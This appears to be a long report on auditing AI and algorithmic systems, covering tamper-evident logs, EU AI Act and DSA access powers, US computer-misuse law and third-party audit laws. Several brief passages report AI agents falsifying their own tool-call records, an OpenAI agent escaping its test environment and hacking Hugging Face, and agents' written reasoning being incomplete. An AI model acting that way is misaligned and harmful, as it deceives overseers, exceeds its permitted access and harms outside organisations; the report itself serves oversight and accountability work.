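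*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a result can be traced without an identical rerun. The operator should keep the input, the exchanges with other systems, the human or automated check of the output, and the result the organisation accepted. If a language model summarised the claimant's letter, for example, the office would keep the letter, the instructions to the model, the summary and the caseworker's approval. An auditor could then judge whether the caseworker should have accepted the summary. But she would have to rely on the log for what the model wrote, so it is even more important that nobody can change the log undetected.

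### Making changes to a log detectable

One way to expose changes is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry = hash(contents of entry, hash of previous entry)

If an official changes the claimant's score from 0.74 to 0.69 in entry 500, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The official can repair the mismatch by recalculating the hashes in entry 501 and every later entry, which takes a computer only moments. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* checks a log by recalculating its chain, so it would accept this rewritten version. It would also accept a log with its newest entries deleted.

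An outsider therefore has to hold a recent hash from the chain. The paper mentions external timestamping services as one option, and a regulator could also keep the hash. If the office later rewrote entry 500, its new chain would not produce the regulator's hash.

A chain is inconvenient for a claimant who wants to check one entry, because she needs information about every later entry to reach the latest hash. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this problem. With four entries, A to D, the office calculates:

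AB = hash(hash(A), hash(B))

CD = hash(hash(C), hash(D))

root = hash(AB, CD)

The office publishes only the root. If the claimant's entry is C, the office gives her the entry, hash(D) and AB. She hashes her entry, combines the result with hash(D) to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get a root. If this matches the published root, her entry was in the log when the office published that root. Together, hash(D) and AB are called an inclusion proof.

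Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs an inclusion proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. For the office's log of 50,000 claims, each proof would need 16 hashes. Each entry should also contain a random number, as in a commitment, so that the claimant can't test guesses about her neighbour's details against hash(D).

Everyone has to see the same root, or the office could show one log to the claimant and another to the auditor. When the log grows, the office publishes a new root and another short proof that the new tree still contains all the old entries in the same order.

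### Whether the entries are true and complete

Kroll says that records must be faithful when created and stay intact until review. Hashes help only with keeping them intact. Like commitments, they can't show that an income figure was correct when recorded. If the office publishes a root hash every midnight, an official can also alter that day's entries before then without leaving a trace.

Hashes also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that hash trees protect records but do not determine which events an organisation records. The office could score a claim three times with slightly different inputs and log only the result it preferred. Numbering the entries would expose a deleted entry, but not a run that was never logged.

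To test whether the log is complete, an auditor needs records that the office doesn't control. If the office's bank recorded 1,163 stopped payments and the log contains 1,140, 23 need explaining. The office could also send each claimant a receipt on the day of the decision, containing the hash of the claimant's log entry. A claimant with a receipt could later ask for an inclusion proof, which the office could not provide if it had left out or changed the entry.

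### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The benefit office's model would probably count as high-risk if the office were in the EU, because the category includes systems that help public authorities grant or withdraw benefits.

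Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the software version, the match score or searches without a match. Article 12 has no such list for a benefit model, so the vendor has to work out which events are relevant.

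Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, as the text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, shows. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. Other laws may set different periods. If the benefit office kept its logs for only six months, it would delete the 12 March entry in September, before the claimant complained. The office would struggle to defend that period as appropriate if claimants had more than six months to appeal.

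None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefit office that bought its model years ago could therefore have until August 2030 to start logging.

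The details may come from technical standards, which are also unfinished. *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, describes logging requirements and a common structure for the information. Voting on that draft closed in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment.

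The European standard matters more for compliance with the Act. Its drafters want the EU to adopt it as a harmonised standard, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Authorities would then presume that a company that follows it meets the matching legal requirements. The standard covers how to choose which events to log, and refers to the international standard.

### Records of what AI agents do

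An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by doing things such as searching files, running other programs and sending messages. An agent in the benefit office might read the claimant's letter, query the tax office, choose between two income figures, send one to the scoring model and draft a letter stopping the payment. The log entry for the score could be complete even though the agent made the decisive mistake earlier, when it chose the older income figure.

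*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, the tools it uses, their settings and output, and the agent's written reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and use them to raise alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the agents' records consistent, even across organisations. The written reasoning may be incomplete, as Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview showed.

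*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for a single chain of records from the user's request to the final action, including any human approval. Rules for vehicle software already require similar traceability. The paper found no equivalent rules for agents in power systems, robotics or communication networks, and predicts that a general requirement will probably come only after an incident.

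An auditor also needs to know which agent acted and for whom. Thousands of agents may run the same model, so the model's name doesn't identify the agent. *From Traceability to Justifiability* quotes a NIST design principle that security-relevant actions should be traceable to the "entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". For agents, this suggests giving each running copy its own identifier and linking that identifier to the model version, the person who set the task and any other agent that passed the work on.

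*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a log format with separate fields for the actor, the system and the deployment, and an optional digital signature. The signature is particularly useful for agents, because an agent can write another agent's identifier in a log but can't produce that agent's signature without the secret key.

Agents may also falsify their own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports falsified tool calls, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts examined. A hash chain would have preserved those false entries as securely as true ones.

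Operators should therefore keep the log somewhere the agent can't write. For example, every request from the office's agent could pass through a separate server that records the command it received and the answer it returned. The agent couldn't change that record, and an auditor could compare it with the agent's own transcript and the tax office's log of incoming queries. The server wouldn't record anything the agent did by another route, so the operator would also have to block other connections.

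### Tracing the steps and explaining the score

Even a complete log doesn't show why the model produced 0.74 from the claimant's details. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* acknowledges that an audit trail can verify the order of events without showing that one caused another.

The auditor's second run, with the corrected income, was an experiment on the model, so it revealed something about cause, but it tested only one change. Suppose she restores the wrong income and removes one of the four past addresses, and the score falls to 0.69. Correcting the income or removing the address would each have kept the claim below the threshold, so the office couldn't truthfully call the income mistake the only reason for the referral.

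The explanation for a score may also lie in the training data. Kroll describes a model that researchers built to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where closer monitoring and more aggressive treatment improved their chances. The model had learned from those results. A log could have recorded every input and score correctly without including the intensive-care rule. Doctors noticed the error because they knew the risks of asthma.

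## Powers of regulators and researchers to obtain access

The benefit office and its vendor hold the logs, the model and the training data, so outsiders need permission or a legal right to see them. In the European Union, the AI Act gives regulators such rights, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, gives some researchers similar rights. US federal law gives researchers no comparable right, so disputes there are mostly about whether researchers may test a system without the owner's consent.

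### When a regulator may see source code

EU countries appoint market surveillance authorities to check high-risk AI systems, a category that would probably include the benefit office's model. The European Commission's *Article 74* page gives the text on their powers. Providers must give these authorities full access to a system's documentation and to its training and test data, as far as the authorities need it for their work. To see source code, a regulator must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions in Article 74(13):

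- She needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy.
- She has exhausted the tests and checks that the provider's data and documentation allow, or they have proved insufficient.

A regulator might need the code to check how the vendor dealt with bias in its training data, but probably couldn't rely on this power only to settle the claimant's dispute over her score of 0.74. The regulator doesn't have to run every conceivable test, because it is enough that the tests did not answer the regulator's question. Suppose the vendor's documents list 20 inputs, but two claims with identical values for all 20 get different scores. Something else must be affecting the score, and the regulator would have good grounds to ask for the code.

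Trying other methods before asking for the code usually makes sense, since data and test results tend to reveal more about a learned model than its code does. But a regulator who follows this order could miss a fault like the one in New York's DNA software, where the documents and test results might have given no reason to ask for the code.

Article 74 doesn't mention weights, but the authorities it covers can also use the EU's general rules on product checks. These let them demand technical information, inspect premises without notice, and buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. A company that doesn't know about the purchase can't prepare for it the way Volkswagen prepared for the laboratory emissions test.

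Article 78 requires regulators and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. They may request only data that they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. A narrow exception covers disclosures that EU trade-secret law permits, for example to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. The claimant and the journalist might therefore learn what the regulator concluded, but they would not normally see the code.

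As with the logging duties, the requirements that the regulator would check do not apply to systems like the benefit office's until December 2027 at the earliest, so she can't use the source-code power for its stated purpose until then.

### Testing general-purpose models

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, the Commission may evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to check a company's compliance when earlier requests for information have not produced enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Article 92 allows the Commission to request source code and doesn't make this a last resort.

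The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The European Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that run it, and the ability to change the system's state while using it. It can demand as much access as the company's own employees have. It may also set a minimum connection speed, so a company can't offer one too slow for a serious test.

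The Commission can require the company to switch off any logging of the Commission's use of the model. This helps keep test questions secret, though the Commission has to trust the company to do it. The company loses its own record of what the evaluators did with its model, but the rules give it some protection by requiring outside experts to commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols.

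When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against organisations such as Apollo Research, which have experience because AI companies hire them, although the rules do not exclude them automatically.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, it may keep a model off the market.

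The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Unsatisfactory answers could give the Commission grounds for an evaluation, which is a separate step.

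In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which retells that report, adds that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. In one of the incidents, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

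Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, and a company could argue that this excludes a model it is still testing. Stan, by contrast, says the Commission can evaluate models before release. This matters to auditors because a company may use a powerful model internally long before customers can.

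*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

### What the Commission may demand from large platforms

The strictest DSA rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists X, TikTok and AliExpress among them and notes that the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026. These companies must pay for annual independent audits and answer directly to the Commission, which can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

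Under Article 69, the Commission's inspectors can enter a platform's offices, copy its records and require staff to explain its algorithms and data handling. They can bring outside experts. Under Article 72, the Commission can order a platform to give it access to databases and algorithms and to explain them, without an inspection. It can also order the platform to keep documents the Commission may need later.

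In January 2025, the European Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and told it to preserve documents about changes to the system until the end of the year. It also requested access to some of X's commercial data interfaces. Internal documents can explain why engineers changed a ranking weight, while X's published code may show only that they changed it.

British regulators have similar powers. In February 2026 the regulator Ofcom demanded detailed figures from Meta, TikTok and X, including the number of users who had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

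### How a researcher applies for platform data

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* page describes two ways for researchers who study risks to EU society to get platform data under Article 40 of the DSA. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts that anyone can read, but they have to apply through a regulator for internal data. A team that repeated Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X's feeds in Europe might request records of which feed its participants had used. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely largely on what participants told them.

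The European Commission (2025) set out the procedure for internal data in a regulation that has applied since October 2025. Together with the DSA itself, it works like this:

1. **Application.** The lead researcher applies through an online portal to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, in the country where the platform has its EU base. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. She can also apply to the coordinator in her own country, which gives a preliminary opinion and passes the application on.
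2. **Vetting.** She must show that she works for a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the project and has disclosed her funding. She must explain why she needs this data for this period, how she will protect it, and how the project will help people understand risks in the EU. She must also promise to publish her results free of charge.
3. **Decision.** The coordinator in the platform's country has 80 working days to decide, but can take longer if it gives reasons.
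4. **Request to the platform.** If it approves the application, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" that fixes the dates and conditions of access. The conditions may include a confidentiality agreement or a secure computing environment that logs what researchers do. The coordinator also publishes a summary.
5. **Objections.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researcher's needs.
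6. **Ruling on the objections.** The coordinator has 15 days to decide. On security and secrecy, it considers what evidence the platform has given, how likely and how serious the harm is, and how far the conditions of access already reduce the danger.
7. **Mediation.** If the platform disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, for which it must pay. The coordinator can refuse to take part.
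8. **Access.** The platform provides the data with documentation, such as codebooks and lists of changes. It can't restrict the researcher's choice of software for the analysis.

A platform therefore can't block access just by calling its data a trade secret, but it can delay access. If everyone uses the full time allowed, about 25 weeks will pass before mediation begins. The platform may also be able to challenge the request through the Irish courts, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. The Irish regulator can also end access it has already granted if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

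### How the first applications fared

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first to apply. They wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and requested public posts and internal material, such as TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator refused their application because it failed five of the regulator's seven criteria.

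Some of the reasons were formal. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don’t succeed* that they could not prove they worked at universities because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. The regulator also found their justification for requesting the data and their security plans inadequate. They had followed practices that had won them research grants, and had applied before much of the official guidance came out. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

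High standards for data access are reasonable when the data may reveal how millions of people behave in private, but they favour universities with money and legal staff. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that researchers need data to win funding but also need funding to complete the application for data.

By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson, an Irish law firm, wrote in 2026 that the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any platform to share internal data.

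### The fine on X and later enforcement

The Commission has done more to enforce the rules on public data. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers.

According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had set restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews of applications, imposed tight quotas and blocked independent access, including scraping. Under the decision, platforms can't use prices to restrict research, reject applicants because of where they work, or use contracts to ban scraping. X had to submit an action plan by mid-April 2026. In February 2026 it asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

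DSA fines had reached €870 million by December 2026, with 86% of that total imposed on the Chinese shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu, according to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). The Commission has also accepted binding commitments from AliExpress on researchers' access to public data. On 4 December it began a six-week consultation on the DSA. The consultation will consider, among other things, how outside groups should take part in enforcement.

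Even a platform that cooperates may give researchers incomplete data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) notes that the DSA doesn't clearly define "publicly accessible data". Platforms therefore decide which kinds of post, account and historical record to include, and researchers may receive something different from what users see. Peers adds that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA, so a researcher who is refused access may have to wait for the Commission to act.

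### Trade agreements that protect source code

Some countries have promised in trade agreements to limit their demands for source code. Under Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since July 2020, none of the three countries may require a company from another to give access to its source code as a condition of importing, selling or using its software. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code". Supporters of such clauses want to stop governments from forcing foreign companies to give up their technology, which could then reach local competitors.

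The article has an exception that lets regulators and courts demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided that they guard against unauthorised disclosure. If the benefit office were in Canada and its vendor in the United States, a Canadian regulator with a complaint about the model could demand the code. A law that made every American vendor file its code before selling a scoring model would be much harder to defend. It is less clear whether "examination" could cover routine checks of a whole class of products. The exception doesn't mention researchers or journalists.

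The agreement leaves two other ways to obtain access. Its digital trade chapter doesn't cover government procurement, so a city could require access to the code in its purchase contract. Article 19.16 protects source code and algorithms, but not training data or test results. A company might argue that learned weights are part of an algorithm expressed in code, although they are stored separately and no programmer wrote them.

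Other agreements have different exceptions. The EU-UK agreement, for example, allows demands from courts, competition authorities and online safety regulators. The United States has become less supportive of these clauses. In October 2023 it withdrew its backing for a source-code rule in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies. The text negotiators published in 2024 had no such rule. This change did not alter the US agreement with Mexico and Canada, whose first joint review was due in July 2026.

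### Testing without the owner's consent

An outsider with no right to internal data can still send queries, set up fake accounts or scrape pages, but many websites forbid these methods in their terms of service. American researchers long feared that breaking those terms might be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has, and prosecutors sometimes treated a website's terms as the limit of authorised access.

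In 2016, Christian Sandvig, who had proposed using fake accounts for audits, challenged the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with several other researchers. Some of them wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by posing as job seekers and employers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. Because this meant the planned research was not criminal, the court did not decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protected it.

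The US Supreme Court interpreted the same law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work. The court ruled by six votes to three that he had not broken the law, because people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad reason. The ruling makes auditors less likely to be prosecuted, but the court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close part of a computer, or whether a contract, such as a ban in a website's terms, can too.

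In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not bring charges merely because someone had created fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites in breach of the sites' terms. The researchers' planned study fits this description almost exactly. But the announcement set a policy for prosecutors, which a later government can change.

Companies can also sue. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published reports on hateful posts on X, partly based on data the group had scraped. X sued in July 2023, claiming that the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

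This was a limited victory for outside researchers. The contract claim failed largely because X wanted compensation for advertisers' reactions to the reports, rather than for harm caused by the scraping. A company whose servers had slowed under thousands of automated queries might have a stronger claim. Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive for a small organisation to fight.

A company can stop an audit without going to court. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. The American rulings also would not allow the journalist in the benefit case to submit test claims, because they concern computer-misuse law, not fraud.

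### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects researchers from penalties if they follow certain rules. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to add one to its terms of service, covering journalists and researchers who worked in the public interest and protected users' privacy. Facebook did not adopt it. US senators announced a legal version, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, in December 2021. They introduced it as a bill in December 2022 and again in June 2023, but it did not become law.

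In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. Researchers risk suspension because someone testing whether a chatbot will help make a weapon sends the same prompts as someone who wants the weapon. Later that year, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for this kind of research, partly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' own rules rather than from copyright law.

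Attackers could call themselves researchers to claim protection. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, and that anyone the companies suspend be offered an independent appeal. Vetting would exclude some attackers, but it could also exclude the independent researchers who most need protection. A company can also withdraw protection that it promised voluntarily.

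The Commission's decision against X comes close to a safe harbour for eligible researchers in the EU, since it prevents a platform from using its terms to ban them from scraping public data. It applies only to research on risks in the EU and to very large platforms and search engines, so it would not protect a researcher testing a small hiring website with invented applicants.

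## Audits by hired or invited auditors

An auditor hired or invited by a company doesn't need a safe harbour, because she has the company's consent. But the company's terms usually determine what she may examine and for how long, who pays her, and what she may publish. Suppose the benefit office's vendor pays a firm to check whether nationality is among the model's inputs. The firm reads the list of 20 inputs and correctly reports that nationality isn't on it. It doesn't check whether address history acts as a proxy for nationality, because the vendor didn't ask it to.

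Some laws now set part of these terms. Two of them, one in New York City and one in the European Union, have already led to published audits.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a yearly audit by an independent auditor before they may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares sexes and racial groups by their impact ratios:

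impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure, though it may be breaking other laws.

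*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor should access the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and according to *Null Compliance* (2024), neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the software's workings or training data.

For that study, 155 students searched for audits by 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and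 only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said it didn't. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. However, people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit and didn't publish it. An employer may have a financial reason to withhold an audit. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

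Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, all they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure, since one audit can report many ratios, and the second sample was larger and more recent.

The data behind the audits was often poor. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data if there is too little real data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores did not measure how the tool treats people.

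In addition, 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women whom the tool advanced, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants came from the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

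Some auditors drew much firmer conclusions than such data allows. One declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

The city did little to correct these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department in charge had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems.

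The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using. The department has agreed to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

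Article 37 of the DSA, which requires yearly audits of very large platforms and search engines, has stricter rules on independence than Local Law 144. For example, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must answer the auditor's questions and provide access to all relevant data and premises.

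The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If she could not examine something or reach a view on it, she must explain why. The platform then publishes the report, but may remove confidential information from the public version.

The first reports, published in late 2024, contained both positive and negative findings. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, but readers learned least about the most disputed points as a result. Anyone who counts only the negative findings will miss these gaps and may think the platform did better than the auditor said.

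Some of the DSA's duties are hard to audit even with full access. An auditor can check whether a platform sent users a reason each time it removed a post, but it is much harder to judge whether its measures against risks to elections or children are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the DSA requires. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists similar uncertainty about which measure of fairness suits a given case among the common obstacles to audits, along with restricted data access.

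### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to make large AI developers hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, became law in July 2026. The audit duty applies to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It starts on 1 January 2028, on these terms:

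- **Independence.** Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- **Access.** The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the Act.
- **Security.** The company may restrict note-taking and copying, make the auditor read documents on its premises, and require confidentiality.
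- **Report.** The auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any important departures, and assess its internal controls. The report must also describe the method, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor has to sign it.
- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full report for as long as it offers a model, plus five years.

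The audit covers only one section of the Act. That section mainly requires the company to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. Because the company writes the framework itself, it could promise a weak test, carry it out, and an auditor might well find that it has complied. The duty to report serious incidents to the state is in a different section, so the audit doesn't have to cover it.

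The phrase "reasonably necessary" could also lead to disputes. The Act doesn't specify whether an auditor may run her own tests on a model or only read about the company's tests. The company could argue that documents are enough to check whether it followed its framework. The auditor could reply that she can't assess a safeguard without trying to get past it.

The security rules protect real secrets, but they can weaken the audit. An auditor who is not allowed to take notes would have to rely largely on memory to compare a claim in one long document with test results in another. A company could avoid this problem by letting her keep working papers on a computer that never leaves the building.

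A company may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The state's Attorney General, the only official who can enforce the Act, also receives the redacted version. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

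Companies may also have trouble finding suitable auditors. Latham & Watkins expects that traditional audit firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

### Registering auditors in California

California passed two laws in 2026 that regulate auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, AB 1405 creates a public register and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", which would check AI companies' safety measures and compliance with the law. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

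The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the bill with two kinds of standard, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for companies that wanted to show they did more than the law required. The state would have had procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresented facts in a report, had a conflict of interest or kept poor records. Under rules like these, the New York auditor that passed tools despite lacking most of the demographic data might have had to defend its work.

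Registration could also exclude useful auditors, depending on how the state defines an audit. The draft of SB 813 counted someone as an AI auditor only if they worked "on behalf of a third party". That seems to exempt academics and journalists who choose their own subjects, which would be sensible. If California required them to register, it could restrict the auditors who depend least on the companies they examine.

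### A voluntary deadline

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies made their original commitments in a September accord and agreed on dates in December. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

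By the same date, each company is to set up an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. This could help if the auditors can comment on the standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when later judging whether the company has met it.

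### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited three outside investigators to examine how the agents had behaved, though no law required it to. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, published in August, describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

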